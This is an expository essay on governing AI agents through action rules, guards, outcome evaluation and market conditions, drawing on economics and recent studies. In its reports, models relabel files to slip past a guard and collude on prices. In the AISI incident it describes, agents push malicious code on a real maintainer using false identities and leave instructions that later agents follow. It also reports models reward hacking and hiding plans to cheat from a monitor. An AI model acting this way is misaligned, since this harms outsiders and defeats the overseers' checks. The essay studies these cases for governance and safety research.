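# Governing AI by Its Actions, Its Outcomes or Its Conditions: Alternatives to Direct Control

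## Direct control and the three alternatives to it

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions with tools, such as sending files, buying goods or writing code, to complete a task with little human supervision. Its operator is the person or organisation that runs it and answers for what it does. The usual way to make agents behave well is direct control, which means shaping an AI system's own goals and decisions. Developers train agents, operators instruct them, and in cautious settings a person approves each step. Lawmakers, courts and market designers seldom have that kind of access to the people and companies they govern, so they use three other methods. They limit which actions may take effect, judge and price results, or change the conditions under which people and companies deal with each other. All three can also be applied to AI agents, with complications.

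Direct control usually aims at alignment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines alignment as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, use the word for the work of producing such a system, and remark that the emphasis at present tends to be on behaviour. (They keep "control" for something else: monitoring a finished system and intervening. That can include outside software that blocks an action whatever the agent has decided, which direct control leaves out.)

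The main tool of direct control is training by reward. A developer has a model attempt many tasks, scores the attempts, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The scores can come from people's preferences between answers, written principles, or tasks with checkable outcomes, such as proofs, puzzles and code that must pass tests. *How to Count AIs* (2026) describes an agent's goals as generalisations from its training data, rewards for approved conduct and for correct answers, its standing instructions, the user's request and its environment. Direct control can act on all of these except the environment.

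Alternatives to direct control are worth considering because developers cannot fully specify what a system should pursue or fully verify what it does pursue. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that human intentions conflict and shift, partly under the influence of AI itself, and that no general procedure can certify a complex system for every situation it may meet. Baum, Binkytė and Jahn (2026), in *Norms at a Price*, trace the problem to training by reward. Scores can reflect only observed behaviour, so an agent that always keeps a norm earns the same score as one that keeps it only when someone may be watching. Agents that behave well alone can also produce bad results together. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, gave 12 tasks to single agents and to teams built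 from the same models. The teams scored higher on the business goal and lower on ethics throughout. When asked how a bank could earn more from consumer loans, a single agent refused to target the most profitable borrowers because that would be predatory lending, while a team proposed to start by identifying customers in low-income postcodes. The gap was much smaller with a newer model, so the alignment of individual agents still matters. Großmann also considers alignment an important but incomplete form of risk control.

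### Two sellers and their agents

Two firms that make the same product might leave the selling to AI agents. Each week, each agent chooses how much to put on the market, and the price falls as the total rises. Economists call this Cournot competition. (In other versions, the agents set prices directly.) *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) uses a form of Cournot competition with several products to study collusion, which is coordination among agents that benefits them at the expense of those they should serve or compete for.

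Suppose, for illustration, that the price in dollars is 100 minus the total number of units sold, and each unit costs $10 to make. If each agent chooses its most profitable quantity given the other's, each sells 30 units, the price is $40 and each firm earns $900 a week. This is an equilibrium, because neither agent can gain by changing its quantity alone. If both hold back to 22.5 units, the price rises to $55 and each firm earns $1,012.50, at the customers' expense. Either agent could then earn about $1,139 in a single week by selling 33.75 units while the other holds back. But they compete every week, so the other agent can respond by selling much more later. The prospect of that response can keep the price at $55 even if the agents never communicate.

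Under direct control, the developer penalises collusion in practice markets, the operator writes "do not coordinate with rivals" into the agent's instructions, or a manager approves each quantity. Training clearly has some effect. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) notes that agents from the AI company Anthropic formed cartels in a simulated vending market and stopped once the company left out certain training. A written ban alone made no reliable difference in the experiments of Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues. The manager's approval works only while the agents trade slowly enough for a person to follow, and Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) warns that existing institutions rest on the assumption that oversight at human speed is enough.

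An action rule permits, forbids or requires a kind of act, whatever its result. For instance, a rule might forbid the two agents to exchange messages or read each other's unpublished sales data. A guard, which is software outside the AI system that checks proposed actions and can block them, could stop a forbidden message before it is sent. The weakness of action rules is that the high price requires only that each agent choose to sell 22.5 units, which is an ordinary act.

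Outcome evaluation judges, rewards or penalises a system or its operator by results, whatever the means. A competition authority could compare the market price with the $40 that competition would produce and fine the operators for the excess, without having to explain how the agents reached that price. But it would need to know the firms' costs. If a unit really costs $32.50 to make, honest competition also leads each agent to sell 22.5 units at $55, and from outside the market looks identical to a collusive one. The authority therefore has to use a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the result people want. It could use the margin over reported costs, but that would give firms a reason to report high costs.

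The remaining approach changes the conditions: the incentives, information and identities in the market, and the procedures for changing its rules. Admitting a third seller with the same costs lowers the competitive price to $32.50. Offering leniency to the first operator that reports a cartel gives each operator a reason to distrust the other. Hiding the rival's sales figures would do little here, since each agent can work them out from the price. Under all of these measures, each agent still chooses its own quantity. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that chooses rules so that self-interested participants produce a wanted result. An institution is a lasting set of rules, roles and sanctions that organises how agents deal with one another. Its designers often also hope for self-correction, meaning that the group and its rules will detect, stop and repair errors without an outside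 controller directing each step.

This leaves open who decides whether an agent has behaved well. *Disentangling AI Alignment* (Baum, 2025) gives the example of Peter, who asks his assistant agent, Adam, to book a table at his wife's favourite restaurant. Adam achieves outcome alignment by getting the booking. But if Adam bribed the staff or threatened the shift manager to get it, execution alignment, which concerns how an agent reaches the result, has failed. Whose standards apply is a separate question. Individual alignment means conforming to Peter's own wishes, while collective alignment means conforming to the norms of a wider community, including its laws. Peter might approve of the threat even if those norms forbid it.

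An operator might be equally happy with a price of $55. Its agent would then be aligned with the operator in outcome and perhaps in execution, and badly misaligned with the customers and with competition law. Direct control in that operator's hands would not prevent the cartel, and might make it run more smoothly. (Some writers, Großmann among them, use "collective alignment" in another sense, for whether a group of interacting agents stays aligned as a group. The sellers raise that problem too.)

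### Ouchi: what the controller can know

The choice between supervising acts and judging results is much older than AI agents. *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms* (Ouchi, 1979) starts from a puzzling difference in staffing between purchasing and warehousing in a large company's parts division. The purchasing department bought about 100,000 different items a year from some 3,000 manufacturers with a staff of 22, while the warehouse that stored and shipped the same items employed about 1,400 people. The buyers asked three or four manufacturers for a quote and let competition set a fair price. The warehouse foremen had to watch people work, check their output at the end of the day and confront the troublemakers.

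According to Ouchi, which kind of control is feasible depends on whether the controller knows which acts lead to good results and whether they can measure those results.

| | Controller knows which acts lead to good results | Controller does not know |
|---|---|---|
| **Results are measurable** | Behaviour control or output control (Apollo moon programme) | Output control (women's fashion boutique) |
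| **Results are hard to measure** | Behaviour control (tin-can plant) | "Clan" control through shared norms (research laboratory) |

In a tin-can plant, someone who sees every step done correctly need not inspect the cans. Nobody can write down what makes a good fashion buyer, but a store can measure a buyer's sales, margins and markdowns on leftover dresses. The Apollo programme could have checked either the steps or the results. It had hundreds of ground controllers monitoring every step because a single failure would have been too damaging. A research laboratory can use neither method, since decades may pass before anyone appreciates a discovery. It recruits people whose long schooling has given them the right values, and sustains those values through rituals such as seminars, society meetings and journal articles.

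Behaviour control corresponds to action rules, and output control to outcome evaluation. Clan control is closest to direct control, because it relies on what the members have come to value. This is awkward for AI because Ouchi falls back on shared values for work that nobody can check, and Baum and colleagues argue that this is exactly the work in which nobody can certify a trained system's values. They add that the threat of exclusion helps to keep people honest but has little effect on a trained system, which loses nothing by being replaced. They concede, however, that something like a good disposition may be unavoidable for norms that need case-by-case interpretation, such as those against misleading framing.

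A competition authority that knows the sellers' costs is in the same position as the boutique owner. Without the cost data, its position is closer to the research laboratory's, which is a reason to spend money on the data before writing more rules. The purchasing department is an early case of control through conditions. Its 22 buyers could work so cheaply only because the manufacturers bid against one another. If the manufacturers' quotes had come from colluding agents, the department would have needed an approach more like the warehouse's.

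### Coglianese: means or ends, micro or macro

Ouchi wrote about managers and their staff, while the regulation scholar Cary Coglianese sorted the rules governments set for firms along two dimensions. *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, a chapter in a 2018 US National Academies report on high-hazard industries, builds on his scheme. The first dimension is whether a rule requires an action (means-based) or a result (ends-based). The second is whether it targets one contributor to a problem (micro) or the problem itself (macro). American car-safety standards are micro, with separate requirements for features such as lighting and braking. The fuel-economy rule is macro because it sets an average for a maker's whole fleet and lets the maker choose weight and engine size.

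| Type of rule | Example from industry | Version for the pricing agents | Usual weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micro-means | Install a particular type of valve | Agents may not exchange messages | Little flexibility, and far from the final harm |
| Micro-ends | Keep sulphur dioxide emissions below a limit | In a test market before launch, agents must keep the price near the competitive level | Someone has to measure the result reliably |
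| Macro-means | Set up and carry out a safety management programme | Operators must analyse how their agents could collude and act on the analysis | Inspectors need the expertise to judge each plan |
| Macro-ends | Keep the workplace free from recognised hazards | Operators repay any overcharge that collusion caused | Firms may underrate the liability, or go bankrupt before they pay |

Means-based rules are action rules, and ends-based rules are a form of outcome evaluation. However, a macro-means rule (often called management-based regulation) directs the acts of the operator's managers, not the agent's. Conditions have no cell in the scheme because it sorts commands to a regulated party, and a condition such as the arrival of a third seller is not a command to anyone. Emissions trading is hard to classify. The chapter calls it micro-ends because each firm's permits set the limit it must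 meet, but the market in permits is also a standard example of mechanism design.

### Where the categories overlap

Ouchi expected never to see a pure case of any type of control, and the same applies to the governance of agents. One rule can cover both an act and its result. The National Academies chapter gives the example of requiring people to use protective equipment (an act) that has passed tests for fire and impact resistance (a result). Such a rule is best split into parts by asking what would count as a breach. A part that an operator can break without anyone being harmed is an action rule, while a part that is broken only if there is a measured result is outcome evaluation. A fine for sending a message to a rival's agent is therefore an action rule, and a fine for overcharging is outcome evaluation.

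A measure is direct control if it needs the agent's cooperation to work. An instruction such as "Do not coordinate with rivals" is direct control because it works only if the agent follows it. The same ban becomes an action rule when it is built into a guard that blocks messages. Training by reward can involve both direct control and outcome evaluation, since developers often score results. Outcome evaluation covers what the score measures and how well, while direct control covers what the system comes to pursue after thousands of such scores.

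Guards are the hardest to classify, because a guard enforces an action rule and is also part of the conditions the agent works under. Baum and colleagues want an enforcement layer outside the system to determine which options the agent has, so that it no longer matters whether the agent thinks it is unobserved. Such a layer both restricts the agent's actions and changes its setting. Older research on rule-governed software agents, which Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues review, treats hard constraints, sanctions and procedures for revising the rules as parts of one institution. The workable division is to discuss guards under action rules when the question is whether a guard can recognise a particular act or should allow it, and under conditions when the question is how guards, sanctions and revisable rules together change the way many agents treat one another.

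## Regulating actions: rules on what AI systems may do

An action rule can stop a harmful act before it does any harm. A guard that blocks confidential files from leaving the company works whether the agent wanted to leak a file, misread its instructions or obeyed an order that a stranger had hidden in a web page, so nobody has to find out what the agent's goals are. Prevention matters most when a fine cannot undo the damage, as with a leaked secret.

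A rule on actions also continues to work when the model changes. Developers replace their models often, and each new model may behave differently under pressure, but a guard that blocks outgoing files works the same way with any of them. Breaches are also easier to prove than under a rule on outcomes. A log can show whether an agent sent a file, whereas proving that two pricing agents charged too much requires cost data that the authority may lack.

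Action rules require someone to name the act in advance and the guard to recognise it when an agent proposes it. Most of the trouble with these rules comes from those two requirements.

### From social laws to electronic institutions

Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz made the idea precise in *On Social Laws for Artificial Agent Societies* (1995). They imagined robots running errands on a grid. A central planner could work out every route, but would have to start again whenever a robot got a new errand. The robots could also negotiate whenever two were about to collide, but that would take time. Shoham and Tennenholtz proposed traffic laws instead. One such law keeps every robot moving along a single winding circuit through the whole grid. Robots then never collide, and none needs to know where the others are going, but a trip to a neighbouring square can take a robot almost all the way round.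 Much of the design work is finding laws that prevent collisions but require shorter detours.

In Shoham and Tennenholtz's general model, a social law removes some of the actions open to an agent in some situations. A law is useful if every agent can still reach its goals, whatever the others lawfully do. A ban on all movement, for example, would prevent every collision but would also keep agents from reaching any goal that requires them to move. They proved that finding a useful law, or establishing that there is none, is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast on every large case. Writing good action rules can therefore be hard even with a full description of the agents and their goals.

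The robots obey because their designer programs them to. In an online market, strangers bring their own software, so there is no guarantee that it will obey. Researchers therefore built the rules into the venue instead of the agents. According to Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, this led to the electronic institution, which specifies roles, stages of interaction, the messages each role may send at each stage, and the moves between stages. It does not regulate the agents' internal workings. In an electronic auction, for example, only a registered buyer can enter the bidding stage, and a bid that arrives after the lot has closed has no effect. By 2004 researchers had software that ran such institutions as a live service.

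### Making an act impossible or punishing it afterwards

The late bid illustrates what this field calls regimentation, in which the system makes the wrong act impossible. Under the alternative, enforcement, the act stays possible, but somebody watches for it and punishes it. The auction needs both because software can ignore a late bid but cannot make a winning buyer pay. The auction house therefore takes a deposit in advance and keeps it if the buyer doesn't pay. Blocking a forbidden act is generally much easier than ensuring that a required one is carried out.

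Punishment works only if the expected penalty exceeds the gain. If a breach earns an operator $10,000 and the authorities catch one breach in 20, the fine has to be above $200,000 to make breaches unprofitable. Operators who cannot pay that much have little reason to fear it. The fine also falls on the operator rather than the agent. Punishment further depends on somebody noticing the breach, and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues describe monitoring as a persistent technical bottleneck in this research because no observer sees everything in an open system.

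Prevention has a different weakness, which is that a mistake in the rule takes effect every time. A guard that stops medical records from leaving a hospital will also stop them when another hospital needs them to treat an unconscious patient, unless its designers made an exception for emergencies. Under a rule backed only by punishment, a doctor can send the records and explain later. Prevention therefore suits acts that are serious, hard to reverse and easy for software to recognise. If an act is wrong only in some circumstances, it is usually better to leave it possible and judge it afterwards.

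### How a guard works

Suppose an agent working for a firm called Alpha receives a confidential file and a task to complete with it. A specialist at Alpha can do the work adequately. A specialist at another firm, Beta, would do it better, but the file may not go to Beta without approval. With a guard in place, the sequence runs as follows.

1. The agent proposes an action in a fixed format, such as "delegate this file to the specialist at Beta". Nothing has happened yet.
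2. The guard reads off the parts that matter: which file it is, who owns it, where it would go and on whose behalf the agent is acting.
3. It looks up the file in a record of permissions. The entry forbids transfers from Alpha to Beta unless someone with authority has approved the transfer, or has authorised a cleaned version and the agent has produced it.
4. If the record permits the transfer, the guard lets it through. Otherwise the file stays where it is.
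5. After a refusal, control returns to the agent. It can use the inside specialist, ask for approval, clean the file if the rules allow that, or give up.

Designers tend to think most about the fourth step, but the third and fifth deserve as much thought. The guard is only as reliable as the record it consults, and operators would soon be tempted to switch it off if a refusal simply ended the task.

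### Shields: guards with a mathematical guarantee

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) describes a guard, called a shield, that comes with a proof of safety. It is designed for systems that use reinforcement learning, or training by reward. The designers supply a safety requirement in formal logic and a model of everything the environment might do after each action. A computer then works out the set *W* of situations from which the system can stay safe forever. It starts with all the situations that meet the requirement, removes any in which every available action might lead outside the set, and repeats this until no more need removing.

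In a situation *s*, the shield permits an action *a* only if every situation that might follow lies in *W*:

permitted(*s*) = { *a* : Next(*s*, *a*) ⊆ *W* }

Here Next(*s*, *a*) is the set of all situations that can follow *a* in the model. The procedure removes any situation that has no permitted action, so every situation in *W* has at least one. A system that starts inside *W* therefore never leaves it, whatever reward it pursues.

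A water tank, an example Alshiekh and colleagues also use, shows why a shield must look ahead. Suppose the tank must never hold more than 100 litres, and opening the valve commits the controller to three seconds of inflow at up to two litres a second. Opening it at 95 litres breaks no rule immediately, but the tank could then reach 101 litres before the controller can close the valve. The shield therefore blocks the valve from opening above 94 litres. At or below 94, it leaves the choice to the learning system, because a shield should interfere no more than safety requires.

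A shield can give the system a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can let the system choose and replace an unsafe choice with a safe one. Either way, the safety guarantee applies only to what the shield's model of the environment includes. Engineers can write down every relevant state of a water tank, but nobody has a model that complete of an office with email, contractors and a shared drive. Guards for language-model agents therefore usually check one action at a time against a list of permissions, without working out what the action might lead to. Experiments are needed to determine whether these checks are good enough.

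### The POLIS study

*Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) reports such an experiment, run as part of POLIS, a research programme on rule systems for AI agents. The example of the file that may not go to Beta without approval comes from this study. In the main experiment, an agent planned a task of this kind and had up to six moves, in which it could do the work, delegate it, transform the file, ask for approval or refuse.

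Sending the file to Beta earned 10 points, or 9 if the agent got approval first. The inside route earned 10 points in the mildest setting and 8, 5 or 2 as the temptation to go outside increased. The scenarios came from six kinds of office work, including law, finance and procurement. In some, the agent had no reason to go outside, and in others the outside route was tempting and forbidden. Some allowed the agent to send a properly cleaned file. Some scenarios contained a trap. The system held both the original permission, which only an approval or an authorised cleaning could change, and an editable label that displayed the current permission. An ordinary change to the file, such as relabelling it, could switch the label to "allowed" while the original ban remained in force.

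X tested 96 cases, covering every combination of four kinds of scenario, six kinds of work and four levels of pressure. It ran each case with four models under each of six conditions, for 384 episodes per condition.

| Condition | Episodes with a violation (of 384) | Tasks completed without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 46 (12.0%) | 86.5% |
| Short written rule | 27 (7.0%) | 90.9% |
| Detailed written rule | 0 | 95.1% |
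| Detailed written rule plus the original permission | 7 (1.8%) | 93.5% |
| Guard that trusts the editable label | 22 (5.7%) | 93.2% |
| Guard that traces the original permission | 0 | 95.6% |

With no rule, violations rose from none at the lowest pressure to about 21% of episodes at the highest. Under the detailed written rule, summarising, translating or relabelling a file did not lift a restriction on it, and no agent tried a forbidden transfer. With the tracing guard, agents tried forbidden transfers in 51 episodes. The guard blocked every attempt, and in 44 of those episodes the agent then finished the task by a permitted route. In the other seven, the task stayed unfinished.

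All 22 failures of the label-reading guard came from the scenarios with the trap. In one typical run, the model DeepSeek V3.2 found that the current policy blocked the more valuable route, relabelled the file and then sent it to Beta. The guard let the file through because its label was now "allowed". Nobody had told the model to look for a loophole, but its instructions mentioned which record the guard checked. DeepSeek accounted for 18 of the failures and a Mistral model for the other four. The other two models never used the loophole. Better models can use it too. In a follow-up on the hardest cases with three more expensive models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got round the same guard in 25% of episodes.

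The written rule and the tracing guard both have zero violations in the table, but for different reasons. The written rule worked because the agents followed it, which makes it direct control, and another model might not follow it. The tracing guard doesn't need the agents' cooperation, but its designers must keep the permission record correct and leave no way around the guard. Oddly, adding the original permission to the written rule produced seven violations, while the rule alone had produced none, and the study does not isolate the reason.

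It is uncertain how far these results apply to real offices. The tasks were short and artificial, most of the models were small, and only the planning agent made decisions. X built the loophole in deliberately, so the experiment measures how often models use a loophole, not how common loopholes are. Zero violations in 384 episodes is compatible with a true rate of nearly 1%. Perhaps most important, the temptation was weak, because a forbidden transfer earned only one point more than an approved one. Agents may break rules more often when the reward is larger, which would be consistent with the finding that the written ban on collusion made no reliable difference among agents seeking market profits.

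A separate experiment found that announcing a limit can lead some agents to treat it as a target. Four agents shared 100 units of computing capacity, and the system capped each request at 30. Among agents that needed less than 30 and had instructions to maximise everyone's welfare, 2 of 256 asked for exactly 30 when the cap was hidden, and 16 did when it was visible. Adding a short instruction to request only what the task needed reduced the number to zero. The effect is small, but anyone who publishes a numerical limit should expect it.

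### What happened when the limits were loose

The tempting route in POLIS was imaginary, but in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people. AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models, according to its *Incident Report*. Each agent had to break into a simulated network and find a protected piece of data. AISI had given the agents access to the open internet, mainly so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

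In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the test's scope. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project, then created false identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and followed them. AISI noticed the activity only when its general security monitoring detected traffic leaving through an anonymity network. It stopped all the runs within about an hour and has found no resulting harm.

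The agents stayed inside the isolated machines that AISI had given them and used a connection that AISI had left open. No safeguard blocked them from the sites where they posted code and messages. AISI had not instructed them to leave outsiders alone, because it had not thought this necessary for models with alignment training. Some runs were misconfigured, so that the agent believed the task had no legitimate solution, but agents also misbehaved in correctly configured runs. AISI had once judged the risk of open access acceptable and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved.

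An explicit ban would probably have made the attack much less likely, but might not have prevented it. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the worst run in a simulation without internet access, stopped it just before the attack, and edited the summary of earlier work from which the model continues. After 16 edits indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, Mythos 5 still attacked in every sample. When they added a section headed "do not attack", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. That 12% failure rate is high for a ban on attacking strangers, though the ban might work better in the main instructions, where operators would normally put it.

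The test conditions were unusual, and 112 runs produced no such behaviour, so the incident doesn't show how often this would happen in ordinary use. But it is evidence against relying on a model's training where the technical limits are loose. AISI (2026) drew the same conclusion, writing that test environments must prevent harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected". AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests until it had tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and reviewed how it designs the tests. Internet access was standard in such tests at the time, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), but now needs a specific justification.

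### Rules in law: Article 5 and law-following AI

Legislatures also write action rules for AI, though they address them to people and companies. The best-known list is Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act. As the guide Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator, explains, the first bans have been in place since 2 February 2025. They cover eight practices:

- manipulating people through subliminal or deceptive techniques;
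- exploiting weaknesses that come from age, disability or poverty;
- social scoring;
- predicting from a person's profile alone that they will commit a crime;
- building face-recognition databases by indiscriminate scraping of images;
- inferring emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons;
- inferring traits such as race or religion from biometric data;
- live biometric identification by police in public places, with exceptions.

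The scraping ban is a pure action rule, because a company can break it without hurting anyone. The ban on manipulation also depends on the result, since it applies only where the technique causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

Two more bans, on systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent and on those that make child sexual abuse material, have applied since 2 December 2026 (European Audiovisual Observatory, 2026). Almost any good image generator can produce such images, so the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) does not ban the capability itself. A provider breaks the ban by selling a system intended to make these images, or one for which they are a foreseeable and reproducible outcome and which lacks reasonable safeguards, such as training it to refuse or filtering its output. A user breaks it only by making the images on purpose.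 These prohibitions therefore depend on intentions, likely results and a judgment about which safeguards are reasonable.

Article 5 works mainly by punishment, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But the safeguards it expects from image generators include guards, so the threat of a fine gives a company a reason to make the prohibited act difficult in advance.

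A list of ten practices leaves out nearly all the wrongs an agent might commit, such as fraud, threats or breaking into a computer. Ordinary law already forbids people to do these things. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose that developers build agents to obey the law too, at least in high-stakes settings such as government. The agent would serve its user loyally but refuse to break a broad set of laws, including the core of criminal and constitutional law, even if ordered to.

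The main worry in *Law-Following AI* is "AI henchmen", agents that would carry out illegal orders. An official who wants to break the law today needs subordinates, and some of them will refuse, out of conscience or fear of prison. Perfectly obedient AI agents would remove that obstacle. Earlier attempts to build law into machines required programmers to translate statutes into code, which worked for only a few simple rules. Language models can read the statutes themselves, so the paper argues that an agent could apply a much wider body of law. It proposes placing legal duties directly on the agents, which does not require giving them rights.

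If developers train the agent to refuse illegal acts, the proposal is a form of direct control based on the law. It becomes an action rule only when something outside the agent checks each proposed act and blocks the illegal ones. This check would be much harder than the one the POLIS guard performed. The guard could check a database to see whether Alpha had approved a transfer, but whether a sales message is fraudulent depends on what the sender knew and what the reader would believe. A checker that could judge this would probably have to be a language model too, and it would make its own mistakes.

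### Gaps in the list

An old objection to rules is that nobody can list every harmful act. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield's *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019) explains the problem in economic terms. Contracts between people always have gaps because the parties cannot foresee every situation, writing out every clause would cost too much, and courts cannot verify everything. In the paper's example, a robot is rewarded for carrying boxes across a room, and somebody puts a vase in its path. A human worker whose contract mentioned only boxes would walk round the vase, knowing that the employer, and if necessary a court, would read an obligation to take care into the contract. The robot has only the reward that its designers wrote down, so it knocks the vase over. The paper is about rewards, but a list of forbidden acts has gaps for the same reasons.

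Both the AISI test and Article 5 had gaps of this kind. AISI did not forbid its agents to deceive outsiders because it did not expect them to try. The European Commission consulted member states in May 2025 for its first review of the Article 5 list, and most of those present saw no need to change it. Only new legislation can change the list, according to the Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* attributes the later ban on sexual deepfakes to a scandal, anger among regulators and a coalition of 57 members of the European Parliament. That ban took effect 22 months after the original eight bans.

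One answer is to list what is allowed and forbid everything else, so that designers do not have to imagine every possible attack. If AISI had let its agents fetch tools from approved sites and post nothing, they could not have posted under false identities. But an allow-list also blocks useful actions that nobody thought to include, and this problem grows with the variety of the agent's work. An allow-list therefore works well for an agent that processes invoices but poorly for a general assistant. Some critics hold that AI is too varied for fixed rules altogether.

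Rules can also be developed in response to failures. *Cheap Code, Costly Judgment* (Davis, Amusuo and colleagues, 2026) follows a software engineer, one of its authors, who spent 12 weeks building a large program with coding agents. When the agents kept making the same kind of mistake, he diagnosed the problem and added a lasting control, such as an automatic check that rejects code with that fault. The product came to 420,000 lines, and the tests, checks, documentation and tools used to control the agents came to 1.16 million. This is a single case, and the engineer was helping to study himself, but it shows that rules can catch up with fast-moving agents. However, each new rule requires at least one failure first, which is tolerable for faulty code but much less so for an attack on a stranger's software.

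Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield look for a different remedy. They think AI systems will need some ability to work out what a community would read into an incomplete instruction, as the human worker does with the vase. This again relies partly on the agent's own judgment, which an assistant with broad duties probably could not do without.

### Harmless acts that add up

A guard that checks acts one at a time can approve every step of a harmful sequence. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite work on individually harmless disclosures that together reveal forbidden information. For instance, one agent might tell a caller that a team of five earns $500,000 in total, and another might tell the same caller that the team earned $410,000 before Dana joined and that nobody else's pay has changed. Neither agent has revealed an individual salary, but the caller can work out that Dana earns $90,000.

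The natural fix is for the guard to record what each caller has learned and refuse the second answer. A shield can do this if its designers include that history in its description of the situation. The tracing guard in POLIS does a limited version, tracking where a file came from however often an agent relabels it. But these records cover only the exchanges the guard handles. If the two agents belong to different companies, each company's guard handles only one harmless answer, and privacy law may prevent the companies from pooling their logs.

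Sometimes there is no forbidden sequence to find, as with the two pricing agents and their ordinary weekly sales. A guard could refuse sales that leave the price too high, but its designers would first need to know the competitive price, and they would then be judging results rather than actions.

### Approval requests

When a rule is uncertain, the obvious fallback is to ask a person. This works for a few requests a day but not for hundreds. The project that Davis and colleagues studied recorded 18,662 changes to its code in 12 weeks, or about 220 a day. A reviewer who spent five minutes on each would need more than 18 hours a day. People faced with that many requests start to click "approve" without reading, and the rule is no longer enforced. Davis and colleagues make the related point that human attention becomes the bottleneck in schemes that keep a person close to every step.

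A better-designed rule requires human decisions less often. The tracing guard in POLIS settled all 51 blocked episodes using the record, without consulting anyone, and in most of them the agent found a permitted route by itself. People are most useful for decisions about changing the permissions themselves, such as whether Beta may have the file at all. These decisions come up less often than individual acts, and each can cover many later acts.

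The AISI incident offers some support for keeping a person at such points. The software project's maintainer read the malicious change and rejected it, even though several apparent strangers were urging its acceptance. AISI cautions that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. A maintainer with 220 requests to review that day might well have approved the change.

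## Evaluating outcomes: rewards, performance standards and liability

Regulators usually call the ends-based rules in Coglianese's scheme performance standards. One example is a limit on a car's tailpipe emissions, whereas a rule that every car must have a particular catalytic converter (a device that makes exhaust less toxic) prescribes the method. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, considers well-made performance standards to be often more effective and efficient than rules that prescribe the method.

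The official who writes such a limit does not need to know the best way to clean exhaust. If an engineer invents a better method, the manufacturer can use it at once, whereas a rule requiring converters would have to change first. The limit also leaves the choice to the people who know most about the engine and gives them a reason to use that knowledge. American presidents of both parties have favoured standards of this kind, as Coglianese recounts in *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (The Regulatory Review).

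The case for evaluating outcomes is at least as strong for AI agents, because any list of forbidden acts has gaps and human approval has limits. A developer who could never have found a proof can still check that it is valid.

Rewards, performance standards and liability all depend on measurement. Coglianese requires that the outcomes a standard achieves be close to those it demands. Neither companies nor AI models can be relied on to keep them close.

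### Rewarding results in training

Developers evaluate outcomes on a very large scale when they train models. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes a typical coding exercise, in which the model receives a snapshot of a software project and a description of a problem, and earns its reward by passing hidden tests. Because the tests check the result, nobody has to write down how to fix the problem.

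A score for the result gives little information about how the model achieved it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known program that was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right end of the level, so the program learned to run to the right.

Developers can reward steps as well as results. Suppose a model writes a 40-line proof with a mistake on line 12. A reward based only on the result penalizes all 40 lines, including the good ones, and gives full marks to a bad argument that happens to reach the right answer. A reward for steps scores each line separately. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI trained one scorer on people's ratings of each step of a solution and another only on whether the final answer was right. Each scorer then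 picked from many attempts at competition mathematics problems. The step-based scorer picked a correct solution for 78% of the problems, and the other did so for 72%.

The drawback of rewarding steps is that someone must be able to recognise a good one, which outcome evaluation was supposed to make unnecessary. In Ouchi's terms this is behaviour control, and a scorer that marks down unfamiliar steps will discourage new methods. A model can also learn to satisfy the scorer of its steps. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model when its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat. Under strong pressure, the model kept cheating but its reasoning no longer revealed the plan. Rewards for steps therefore work best where people already know the right steps and the result is slow to arrive or hard to check.

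### How models exploit their scores

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines reward hacking as behaviour that maximises a proxy measure while bypassing or damaging the intended objective. To measure it, researchers must distinguish cheating from honest mistakes. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) changes the tests in coding tasks to contradict the written instructions, so a model can pass only by violating those instructions. On one set of these tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time, and a better prompt cut that to 1%.

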